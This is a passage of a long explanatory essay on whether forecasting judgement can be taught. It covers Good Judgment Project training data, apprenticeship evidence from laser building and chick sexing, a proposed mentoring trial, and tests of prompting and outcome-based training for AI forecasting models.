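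Effort doesn't seem to explain most of the gain from training. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on the tournament and untrained ones 4.1, which is not a significant difference. The gap in how often the two groups updated their forecasts was by far the largest in the third year, when the gain in accuracy was smallest. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they allowed for when people first forecast and how often they updated. Atanasov and colleagues attribute about 17% of the benefit to more frequent updating, with a margin of error from zero to about a third.

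First forecasts, which Atanasov and colleagues scored separately, are a better test because they come before any updating. Among people with similar updating habits, training improved first forecasts by 0.039 on a standardised scale (standard error 0.021), just short of statistical significance.

That figure probably understates the benefit of training, because it compares people who make revisions of the same size. Training also led people to make smaller revisions, which are largely a sign of a good first forecast, so the comparison leaves out part of the gain. Training reduced the size of revisions by 0.22 standard deviations, and revisions one standard deviation smaller went with a first forecast that was 0.121 better. Adding back 0.22 × 0.121, or about 0.027, gives a total of about 0.066. Over the whole life of a question, training improved scores by 0.098, so roughly two-thirds of the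 gain may have been present in the first forecast.

This gives hope that people's quick judgements can be improved, but a trained forecaster may have spent 20 minutes looking for a base rate before giving a first forecast.

### The same idea in another tournament

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA's later tournament, provided a second test with different people. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes an eight-month trial in 2019 with 547 workers recruited online. In their second active week, some of them took a course of about 30 minutes, told as a cartoon story, on probability and how far to trust the statistical forecasts that some participants could see. The control group read popular articles about forecasting that contained no advice on accuracy. This is a fairer comparison than no training at all, because both groups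 spent time on something that looked useful.

After training, the trained group was more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations, and the researchers had checked that it wasn't already ahead. A gain of that size would move an average forecaster past about 71% of untrained people. It can't be compared directly with the 10% figure, which measures something different. If we divide the Good Judgment Project's gains by the spread between its forecasters, they come to about 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations in the first two years and 0.3 in the last two, so the results of the two tournaments are quite similar.

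Benjamin and colleagues also compared an animated version of the course with one that used still pictures. People who saw the animation did better, by roughly 0.35 standard deviations according to the reported test. So presentation seems to matter a great deal, perhaps because people pay more attention to animation. But the animation group also made slightly more forecasts per question and attempted about 5% more questions, so effort may again explain part of the difference.

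### Better explanations without better forecasts

A more recent analysis by Karvetski and colleagues is less favourable. It compared 214 trained and 199 untrained people who joined the Good Judgment Project in its second, third or fourth year. The comparison used the scores described earlier, which a language model gave to people's written reasons.

Training changed how people wrote their rationales. Trained newcomers averaged 42.5 words and untrained ones 29.0. After allowing for length, the trained group used more statistics, more facts, more news and more of the recommended practices, such as checking past trends. These are largely the habits the researchers had taught. Appeals to gut feeling were slightly rarer, but that difference could have been due to chance.

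The training apparently taught people to write like good forecasters, but it hardly changed their accuracy. In the second year, trained newcomers were more accurate by 0.34 standard deviations, but there were too few of them to rule out luck. Over all three years, the difference was 0.01.

In the earlier study, Chang and colleagues also looked at newcomers separately and report that training improved their scores by 10%, 3% and 7% in the same three years, though none of these gains was significant on its own. Combined, the gains amount to about 0.28 standard deviations, with a 95% range from about 0.1 to 0.5, compared with about −0.2 to 0.2 for Karvetski and colleagues' figure. A true benefit of 0.1 or 0.2 would fit both results.

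The two studies also counted different people. Chang and colleagues included only people who had answered more than 30 questions, which removes much of the luck from each person's average. Karvetski and colleagues included only people who had written something to analyse. Because training made people write more, unenthusiastic forecasters were probably more likely to qualify if they had been trained, which would make the trained group look worse than it was.

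Another possibility is that people need time to put the rules to use. Among returning forecasters, the trained groups led by 13% in the second year and 9% in the third, compared with 10% and 3% among newcomers. The returning forecasters had taken the training more than once and used it on dozens of questions. But people who found the training useful may also have been keener to return.

The online workers in the later competition may have gained more than the project's newcomers because they had more to learn, since the project's volunteers were unusually well educated. It may also have helped that the online workers had to make at least five forecasts a week to earn their $20, so they had to start applying the course at once. There is little direct evidence for either explanation, and Benjamin and colleagues give no margin of error for the 0.56.

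### Learning to attach the right number

Calibration should be one of the easier parts of forecasting to teach, because a forecaster can correct overconfidence without learning anything about politics. When forecasters in the Good Judgment Project said they were 100% sure in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. Those forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.30 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, and would have scored 0.21 if the forecasters had said 70%.

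Practice with feedback can produce this kind of improvement. In a 1980 study, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and say how sure they were of each answer. The participants then saw how well their confidence matched their results. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. These gains carried over to some other probability tasks but not all, so someone who has practised on trivia may still be overconfident in forecasts about coalitions.

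Training can improve calibration without improving knowledge. Stone and Opel (2000) taught people to judge which period works of art came from. Feedback on confidence improved their calibration but not their ability to tell the periods apart. Lessons about art improved that ability but also made people more overconfident. In the same way, Ruth could learn from trivia questions what being 70% sure feels like, but they wouldn't teach her which prime ministers are in trouble.

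The tournament training covered overconfidence in general terms, and it carried over to forecasts of real events such as wars, elections and resignations. Mellers and colleagues found that it improved both the forecasters' calibration and their ability to separate events that happened from those that didn't. Forecasters can get better at separating events without learning new facts about the world, for example by no longer reacting to irrelevant news. Using a model, Satopää and colleagues attributed nearly all of the training's benefit to this kind of reduction in noise.

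### Rules of thumb

Forecasters also pass on much shorter rules. A common one is to favour the status quo, and the project's scenario course included a version of it. Among the questions where Atanasov and colleagues could identify a status quo, 77% ended without a change. Giving every change a 23% chance would have scored about 0.35 on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with 0.36 for an average untrained forecaster in their study and 0.34 for a trained one. The comparison is rough because those averages include other kinds of questions, but a beginner who knew only the rule and the 23% figure would have scored about as well as one who had taken the whole course.

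The rule can improve forecasts only so much, because it gives every government the same chance. It also looks wrong whenever something unusual happens. In September 2011, the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One such result isn't a reason to reject the rule, but someone who judges rules by memorable cases might abandon a good one because of it.

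Tetlock and Gardner end *Superforecasting* with a longer list, which they call commandments. Several ask the forecaster to find a balance, such as between overreacting and underreacting to news. Ruth could agree with that and still not know whether a resignation should move her forecast by two points or ten. Tetlock and Gardner recognise the problem. Their last commandment is not to treat the others as commandments, and like Polanyi they use the example of riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a physics textbook.

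### From trained novice to superforecaster

Mellers and colleagues reported forecasting scores for the second year, where lower is better. In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone scored 0.46, trained people working alone scored 0.42, and superforecasters scored 0.25, so training closed about a fifth of the gap between untrained people and superforecasters. In the last week the scores were 0.26, 0.24 and 0.07, and training closed about a tenth of the gap.

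Those figures exaggerate the personal gap, because superforecasters had excellent teammates and made 7.8 forecasts per question. We can estimate the gap without their teams by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, which puts the top 2% of forecasters an average of about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Adjusting for luck with the year-to-year correlation of 0.65 reduces that to about 1.6. Training improved scores by 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations in the project's main results, or between a fifth and two-fifths of that gap. That would move an average forecaster to between the 62nd and 73rd percentile, or less far if the newer analysis of beginners is right.

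People could also reach the top without the course. The project chose its first 60 superforecasters by taking the five best people from each of 12 experimental groups, and four of those groups had received no training. So 20 of the 60 hadn't taken the course, although they only had to beat others in their own group.

Trained novices may have fallen short because the written guidelines leave out something important or because the novices applied them badly. The novices rarely cited comparison classes, which suggests poor application. But several of the political guidelines list a topic but not what to conclude about it, so the text is also incomplete. Testing a reader who applied every line to every question would help separate the two explanations, and researchers can now try this with AI systems.

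If Ruth's Brier score is 0.18 and Karim's is 0.16, even a modest improvement of 10% would bring hers to 0.162, almost level with his. She would probably improve less, because she already follows the one guideline clearly linked to accuracy, which is to start from a base rate.

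## What practice, apprenticeship and close study of experts can pass on

Written guidelines don't specify how far a resignation should change Ruth's forecast. If she worked beside Karim for a year, she could see how he adjusted his own forecasts after hundreds of resignations. She would give her forecast, hear his, and learn where he thought she had gone wrong. She might also notice which parts of a news story he read twice.

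Ruth could learn faster from Karim's forecasts than from outcomes. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of falling. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so it differs from 0.3 with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. If Karim's forecasts differ from the true probability by a standard deviation of 15 points, one forecast is as informative as about nine outcomes of similar questions, because (0.46/0.15)² is about 9. She also gets his forecast immediately, instead of waiting three months for the outcome. But if Karim overestimates every troubled government's chance of falling by 10 points, Ruth will learn to do the same, and they can correct the error only by checking outcomes.

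### The laser that nobody could build from an article

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric current through the gas tends to collapse into a spark, but a laser needs an even discharge. The laboratory solved this by using pulses too short for a spark to form. Anyone who had built a simple version could build another in a few days.

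Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique for building a TEA laser reached Britain by interviewing scientists at seven British laboratories and, later, at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Two scientists described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

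Researchers would often visit a laboratory with a working laser, go home, fail to build their own, and then visit or telephone again, because the people with working lasers didn't fully understand why their lasers worked. In a later Physics Today *Q&A*, Collins explains that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. Visitors had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode, so they built one too. People working from a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

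Visitors could copy the frame without knowing what it was for, so working beside an expert can pass on a cue that neither person has noticed. It can also pass on mistakes. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. An apprentice might likewise copy one of Karim's habits that has nothing to do with Karim's accuracy.

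The study is weaker evidence that the knowledge could never be written down. "Keep the wire short" is an easy instruction to write once somebody knows that the length matters. Some scientists also held back information, answering visitors' questions but volunteering nothing, and one admitted telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". By the time Collins wrote, one journal had printed a far more detailed article, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to follow it, and had first telephoned the people who wrote it to check the measurements. In his later work on sapphire, Collins suggested that a small addition to experimental reports would help other scientists repeat the experiments.

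Collins also had no comparison group of laboratories that worked on the laser for as many hours without any contact. Laser builders could see at once whether the machine worked, an advantage that forecasters lack.

### A one-minute lesson in sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate male and female chicks soon after hatching, to avoid wasting feed on males. The visible difference is in a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent. Professional sexers look at each chick for about half a second and sort about 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports their claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

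*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes much of what expert chick sexers see. Biederman had looked at 18 published pictures from time to time for almost two decades without working out how the sexes differed. He and Shiffrar then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each picture. In the circled areas, they saw that the male bump was rounded outwards and the female one was flat or hollowed. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference.

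They turned this into a one-page sheet with sketches, which took about a minute to read. It explained how to find the bump, and that a male's looks round like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flattish or like an upside-down pine tree. People with no experience sorted the 18 pictures twice, the second time in a different order. Some of them read the sheet in between.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
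|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | – |

After the lesson, the novices also tended to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This comparison is close to the test proposed at the start for a written account of Karim's method.

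The researchers didn't assign people at random. Those who read the sheet were at a university in California and the others were at one in New York State, though the two groups began at almost the same level. The comparison with professionals is also unfair to them, because the pictures showed mainly rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can press on the bump and watch its shape change. In one picture, the angle made a hollow look like a bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong.

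The novices also could not have done the job. Their expected accuracy was about 90%, allowing for how common each type is. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers 1 cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right 97.2% of the time to break even. At 90% accuracy, a novice would have lost 2.6 cents per chick.

The professionals estimated that they took about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They spent most of those years learning rare types in which the usual difference is hard to see. They had trained by sorting live birds and having experts check their work, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types would have shortened the later training as well.

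Chick sexing was easy to write down because one feature settles most cases. That feature has two main forms, looks much the same from any angle, and is visible at the moment of judgement. Dissecting the bird can confirm the answer. Biederman and Shiffrar give another example of a skill that can be stated in one sentence. In a set of seven tanks, those with a completely rounded rear turret belonged to the Warsaw Pact. They add that people find it extremely hard to learn rules that combine several independent features.

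Someone could give Karim the news files on 50 past governments, ask him to mark every line that changed his forecast, and look for what the marked lines have in common. The marks may not capture everything he uses, because political forecasts probably depend on many weak cues, some of which matter only in combination, and he can't mark something that is absent from the files, such as a missing interview.

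### Interviewing experts about hard cases

Researchers call the systematic version of this work cognitive task analysis. The methods vary, but an interviewer using one of the commonest would study Karim's forecasting roughly like this:

1. Ask him to choose a difficult question on which his judgement made a difference, and to tell the story of how he forecast it.
2. Draw up a timeline and mark each point at which his number changed, or could have changed but didn't.
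3. Go back to each point and ask what he noticed, what he expected to happen next, and what would have led him to a different number.
4. Ask what a beginner would have missed or misread.
5. Repeat this with several good forecasters, and turn the cues and decisions they share into practice cases.

These questions are better than asking Karim why he said 60%, because they keep him focused on a particular case and cover things that people rarely mention unprompted. His answers still rely on memory, so he may give a plausible cause instead of the real one, as Nisbett and Wilson warned. An interviewer can guard against this by checking whether the cues he names predict his forecasts on new questions.

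Training built on these interviews seems to work well. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Colleen Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon found that it improved results by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, though the benefit varied widely with the method and the setting. That is more than the 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations that the Good Judgment Project gained from its short course. But much of this research concerns tasks like surgery, where experts largely agree on the right steps and an instructor can see whether a trainee follows them, whereas an instructor cannot tell whether a forecast is right by watching someone make it.

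Gary Klein's ShadowBox method lets many trainees learn from a few experts, who needn't be present. Trainees read a realistic story that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a short list of options, such as pieces of information to seek next, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and write down what they missed that the experts noticed.

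Ruth might rank four news items by how much each should change her forecast about the coalition. If she puts the minister's furious television interview at the top and Karim's panel puts it at the bottom, she learns something useful about which signals to ignore. This holds even if the panel's stated reasons are wrong, because the experts' rankings come from their judgement and not from their theories about how they judge.

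Klein's group has reported that trainees' rankings move closer to the experts' after such sessions. In forecasting, a teacher would also need to know whether the trainees' forecasts become more accurate. If the experts share a mistaken theory, trainees will agree with them more and forecast worse. The panel should therefore consist of people with good track records, and a trial should score trainees' forecasts against what happened.

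### What practice does for weather forecasters

Meteorologists have studied the effects of schooling and practice for longer than political forecasters have. In 1996, Paul Roebber and Lance Bosart attributed differences in forecasting skill more to experience than to education. They also warned that forecasters' skills are likely to fade without regular use.

Practice isn't enough by itself, even with quick, clear feedback. *Weather Forecasting as a Learning Tool in a Large Service Course* (Suess, Cervato and colleagues, 2013) describes an introductory course at Iowa State University in which about 200 students each spring, most of them not studying meteorology, had to make at least 25 forecasts each. On more complex matters, such as whether the wind would bring in warmer or colder air, the students did no better than a rule that assumed current conditions would continue. Offering prizes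 halfway through the 2011 course had mixed effects at best.

Twenty-five forecasts may be too few, and offering a prize doesn't teach a student which part of the weather map to look at, so it helps to have an experienced colleague who can point it out. A colleague can also show the student rare cases. Suppose the computer's temperature forecast is badly wrong on one day in 50. A trainee who forecasts daily for one town will see about seven such days a year, but a supervisor who has saved old examples could go through 50 of them with a trainee in a week. Meteorology teachers have also built a simulator that replays past days, so that students get their scores almost at once.

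### What teammates gave each other

In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters could learn from one another by discussing questions on a website in teams of up to 25. The table shows the first-year scores Mellers and colleagues report for people with no training and for people who had taken the probability course. Scores are on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, and cover questions open for at least a month.

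| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Untrained, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Untrained, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Trained, alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Trained, seeing others' forecasts | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Trained, in a team | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Teams helped most near the end of a question. Among untrained people, the advantage over working alone grew from 0.02 in the first week to 0.09 in the last. We would expect this if teammates mainly passed on news. If they had taught each other better judgement, they should have started each new question closer to the truth. Trained teams did start 0.05 ahead, but people who saw only the numbers started 0.04 ahead, so very little of the teams' early lead seems to have come from conversation.

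Team members who wrote more comments were also more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2 in both years, but keen people probably both comment more and forecast better. Team members had also received extra instruction in explaining and criticising forecasts, and they attempted fewer questions than people working alone, so working together was not the only difference between the teams and the other groups.

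The five elite teams come closest to an apprenticeship, since in each, 12 superforecasters worked together for a year. Mellers and colleagues believe that working together sped up their learning. But the project didn't compare them with equally good forecasters who kept working alone, and it didn't have team members work alone again to see whether they kept their gains. So we don't yet know whether being in a good team improves people's own forecasting skill or only the forecasts they make while they are in the team.

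### Predicting one person's conclusions

An apprentice who has absorbed an expert's judgement should be able to predict what the expert will say. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small experiment in predicting one researcher's judgements. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in books, chose 10 claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. Forecasters predicted how accurate she would judge each claim to be after about 45 minutes of research. She then researched eight of the claims, chosen at random.

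Nineteen of the forecasters came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments, whom the organisers had met mainly through effective altruism events and other forecasting platforms. The organisers later ran a similar experiment with workers recruited online. Forecasts received a logarithmic score, on which 0 is perfect. The first group's average forecast scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. The online workers scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5% chance.

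The online workers didn't know who would judge the claims, put in less effort, and didn't use the more flexible ways of expressing uncertainty. Any of these could explain much of the gap between them and the first group, so the first group's success may not have come from knowing how people in Van Nostrand's circle think. They could also have studied her reasoning without meeting her, because she had published more than ten such checks.

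Van Nostrand's own first guesses, after three minutes on each claim, also scored about −4. The mailing-list group, who could see her guesses, predicted her considered opinion far better than she had. The organisers think much of the improvement may have come from adding uncertainty to her guesses. Her quick judgements may therefore have been in roughly the right direction but far too confident, and practice with feedback can correct overconfidence.

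The organisers showed Van Nostrand the forecasters' sources and arguments, but not their probabilities, before she reached her conclusions. This may have moved her towards their answers. With only eight claims, a few lucky predictions could also make a large difference.

The companion essay, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, argues that a learner can often predict many of a better judge's beliefs before becoming as good a judge, and that doing so is a sign of progress. It adds that people should listen carefully to someone who can predict their view and still disagrees, because that person probably knows something they don't. Ruth could apply both ideas by writing down her own forecast and her prediction of Karim's on every question. If her predictions of his numbers improved, she would be learning how he thinks. When she still disagreed with him, the outcomes would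 show over time whether she should copy him.

### A trial of apprenticeship

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of apprenticeship in geopolitical forecasting. A trial could randomly assign novices to five groups and have every group practise on the same 200 questions for the same number of hours.

| Group | What novices get after each practice forecast |
|---|---|
| Practice | The outcome |
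| Text | The outcome, and a guide based on interviews with the mentors |
| Numbers | The outcome, and a mentor's forecast |
| Mentor | The outcome, a mentor's forecast, and ten minutes of discussion with the mentor |
| Companion | The outcome, an average forecaster's forecast, and ten minutes of discussion with that person |

The mentors would be people with long and excellent track records, whether or not they could explain how they make their judgements. The companion group is included because, in the sapphire case, visits also gave the Glasgow scientists a reason to persevere. If novices improve as much with a friendly but ordinary forecaster as they do with Karim, then Karim is giving them encouragement rather than passing on his judgement.

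Novices can't wait months for each outcome, so the practice questions would have to be old ones, with news files that stop on the day of the forecast. The organisers would choose events that few people remember and check that neither novices nor mentors knew the outcome. If five novices shared each discussion, a mentor would spend about 33 hours on 200 questions.

After the practice, everyone would work alone on 120 new questions about the future. They would have ten seconds to answer each question in a random half, and 20 minutes to research each of the others. The organisers would score the two halves separately, because a mentor might teach novices where to look things up without improving their first guesses. They would repeat the test six months later, with no further contact in between, to see whether any improvement had lasted.

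Sixty questions of each kind should be enough. The tournament results for people who worked alone imply a reliability of about 0.76 for a set that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in underlying skill between two groups, each group would need about

16 / (0.3² × 0.76) ≈ 235 people.

With 200 questions of each kind, it would still need about 195 people, so adding questions soon helps less than adding people. Novices who share a mentor will also tend to get similar results. If those results correlate at 0.05, assigning five novices to each mentor raises the requirement by a fifth, to about 280 people and 56 mentors. For comparison, the Good Judgment Project had 60 superforecasters in its second year. Ten-second guesses may be less reliable than the tournament's forecasts, so a small pilot should measure their reliability before anyone sets the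 numbers of people and questions.

If the text group did as well as the mentor group, the interviews would have captured what mentors can teach. If the numbers group did as well as the mentor group, novices would need many examples of good judgement but no conversation, so one expert could teach thousands. If only the mentor group improved its ten-second guesses, the organisers could ask those novices to write down everything they had learned, then give those notes to a new group. If the new group didn't improve, that would be good evidence that forecasters can pass on a skill without being able to put it into words.

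## What AI forecasters show about writing the skill down

Novices may not benefit from a written guide because they forget it, get bored or run out of time. A language model can work through the same instructions on every question. Researchers can have a model answer the same questions with and without a forecaster's rules, then compare the Brier scores. They can also train a model on the outcomes of past questions to see whether it improves without written rules.

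### Putting the rules in the prompt

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, tested written rules on four models from 2024 in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events after their training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of 37 other prompts added an instruction. The table shows how some of these prompts changed the Brier score, with negative numbers for improvements.

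| Added instruction | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of how often similar events happen | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Start from a prior probability and update it | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and choose one | +0.033 |

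Only the two largest changes, both for the worse, were statistically significant. The study could have detected a benefit as large as that of the Good Judgment Project's course, which improved people's scores by about 10%. For these models, a 10% improvement would be about 0.02, nearly four times the standard error of about 0.0055 that the results imply for each prompt. The study could have missed a benefit half that size, and the two prompts about base rates may have produced one. They did significantly better than the control in a simpler analysis, which treated all the forecasts as independent.

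The prompt about updating a prior probability seems to have added noise to the forecasts. Their variance was 0.034 with the control prompt and 0.062 with this one. If the extra variation were pure noise, it would worsen the Brier score by the difference, 0.028, and the score actually worsened by 0.030. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also increased the variance, but the score didn't get worse, so some of that extra variation must have been information.

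In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts and added two models that reason before they answer. Again, no prompt reliably helped. Superforecasters wrote one of the prompts, which had the model estimate the odds of the event, then estimate them again assuming various related statements were true. This prompt made the score worse by 0.023.

The rules may still be useful despite these failures. A model trained on many pages about forecasting may already start from base rates, so repeating the advice adds nothing. The models also couldn't search for similar past cases, so they had to rely on base rates learned in training. A better test would use rules that aren't in any model's training data, such as a guide based on interviews with Karim.

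### Forecasters who turned their habits into instructions

Some forecasters have tried to build their own methods into bots, which are programs that use language models to research and answer questions without human help. In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people who had won prizes for their forecasting bots, many of whom were forecasters themselves. The builders wrote prompts that called for open-mindedness and structured thinking, and they had their bots look for base rates. Many also had several models forecast separately before combining the answers, much as a panel of experts might.

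Much of this work did not help. One builder, drawing on professional forecasting experience, had six bots each imagine a low, middle and high scenario and then split each scenario into three more. The final forecast combined all 54 predictions, but the resulting bot was one of the less competitive in the group. The builder of a top-five bot found that the model did better without elaborate additions, and concluded that "complexity is unintuitively bad". That builder also tried simulations, and another tried statistical tools, but neither helped enough to keep.

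That top-five builder credited thorough research instead. On a question about how many cities a website listed, the bot counted 29 dots on an image of the page. It also found that the page dated from 2022 and that its author had since changed jobs, so an update was unlikely. It gave 29 a 90% probability, and the builder says the question went very well. The builder added the case to the bot's prompt as a model for future research. This is close to what Collins calls ostensive knowledge, because the builder taught a kind of curiosity by pointing to an example.

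Adding a sentence to the prompt could also prevent serious mistakes. One bot forecast with near certainty that a share price would go above a given level because it had already done so in the past, although the question was about the future.

These are the builders' own accounts, and few builders had tested their changes properly. One used 17 questions, and another used between 30 and 100, at about $1 per question. If scores vary as much as in the earlier calculation for Ruth and Karim, an improvement must be about 0.04 or more for a 100-question test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Builders could therefore easily have dropped habits that helped by 0.01 or kept ones that did nothing.

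There is also some evidence that a bot's design matters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, surveyed 39 bot makers after its autumn 2025 tournament and concluded that scaffolding (the prompts, tools and steps around a model) makes a much larger difference when everyone uses the most capable models. But scaffolding includes search tools as well as rules of thumb, so this finding is compatible with the view that research matters most.

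### Breaking questions into parts

Breaking a question into smaller ones, a traditional forecasting habit, did better in a larger test. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an AI agent write three to five smaller questions for each of 500 main questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, and Gemini 3 Pro then used the research and forecasts to answer the main ones. Gemini's Brier score improved by about 6%, from 0.141 to 0.132.

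The evidence for the improvement is slightly weaker than the paper's abstract suggests by calling it significant. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the 500 questions, the forecasts with smaller questions did better in 94.4% of the samples. Answering the smaller questions also involved extra research, most of it done two days later, so more or fresher news may explain some of the gain.

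The gain came from calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while discrimination worsened slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. The smaller questions seem to have brought the model's probabilities closer to how often events happened, without making it better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The method also avoided the problem Hickman had when forecasting Xi Jinping's future. Gemini 3 Pro used the smaller forecasts as evidence and didn't have to multiply them together, so small errors couldn't compound in the same way.

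### Training on outcomes

A model can also learn from results without any written rules. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model this way on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model has about 14 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. For each question, it read news headlines from before a chosen date, wrote out some reasoning and gave a probability p. Its reward was

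−(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score with a minus sign, so a better forecast earns a higher reward.

In one version of the method, the model answers each question four times. The training program compares each answer's reward with the average of the four, then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Suppose the model gives four different probabilities that Ruth and Karim's coalition will fall. The table shows how far each reward is above or below the average.

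| Forecast | Government falls | Government survives | Average if 30% of such governments fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.28 | +0.17 | +0.034 |
| 35% | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.041 |
| 50% | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.004 |
| 65% | +0.24 | −0.21 | −0.079 |

If this government falls, training on that one result pushes the model towards 65%, which is too high. Over many similar cases, training pushes it towards 35%, the answer closest to the true rate. This works like the rule for adjusting Karim's cue weights, except that nobody has to choose the cues.

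According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a model rewarded with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is likely to become overconfident. If an event has a 70% chance, answering "yes" earns the same reward whether the model assigns it a probability of 70% or 100%.

A Brier reward can also lead to forecasts that are too extreme if the training program rescales it badly. The standard method takes each reward's difference from the average and divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model gives two answers, 0% and 10%. Nine times in ten, the event doesn't happen and 0% scores better by 0.01. The tenth time, 10% scores better by 0.19, which outweighs the nine small losses. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the small and large differences count equally, so training favours 0%, the answer that scores better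 more often. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale with the division, compared with 7.9% without it.

The Brier score may not be enough to train a model on open-ended questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that had to name an outcome and give its confidence. When confidence is low, a correct guess barely changes the Brier score, so the score does little to reward better guesses. Adding a separate reward for correct answers improved the model's accuracy.

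### Keeping the answers out

A model may seem to predict an event when it has already read about the outcome. Researchers call this leakage, and it can affect both training and testing. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each training question only once, in chronological order, because repeated exposure made it memorise outcomes. All the test forecasts were dated after the last training question had resolved. They also used another model to find news items that revealed later events, and removed the affected questions.

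Questions like "Will this government fall before 2030?" create a less obvious problem. If such a question has already resolved, the answer is almost certainly yes, because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2030. The researchers therefore tested the model only on questions that were due to close by the time they collected them.

FutureSearch ran other checks on Claude Opus 5, whose training data extended to around the dates of its test questions. The model got none right when asked about five surprising events from May 2026, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby. If it had been relying on remembered outcomes, its lead over other models should also have shrunk on later questions, but it didn't.

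### Outcomes against written procedures

Before training, Turtel and colleagues' model scored 0.215 on 1,265 test questions (lower is better). Training on 10,000 questions improved its score to 0.199. Adding 100,000 computer-generated questions and averaging seven runs improved it to 0.190. OpenAI's much larger o1 model scored 0.202. Market prices did far better than either model, at 0.151.

In a newer study, *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared training a model with giving it a written procedure. They trained the model to search for news and to forecast, using 1,028 events that took place after its release. They also gave the untrained model a procedure called BLF, which has it keep an explicit record of its beliefs and revise it while searching. The table gives Brier scores on two sets of new questions. These scores are higher than those above because many of the questions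 had more than two possible answers.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds for every answer | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| Untrained model | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Untrained model with BLF | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| Model trained on outcomes | 0.626 | 0.528 |

The written procedure produced a little over half as much improvement as the training did on the first set, and about a quarter as much on the second. Instructions can therefore capture part of the skill, at least when they direct a search for evidence and don't just offer advice.

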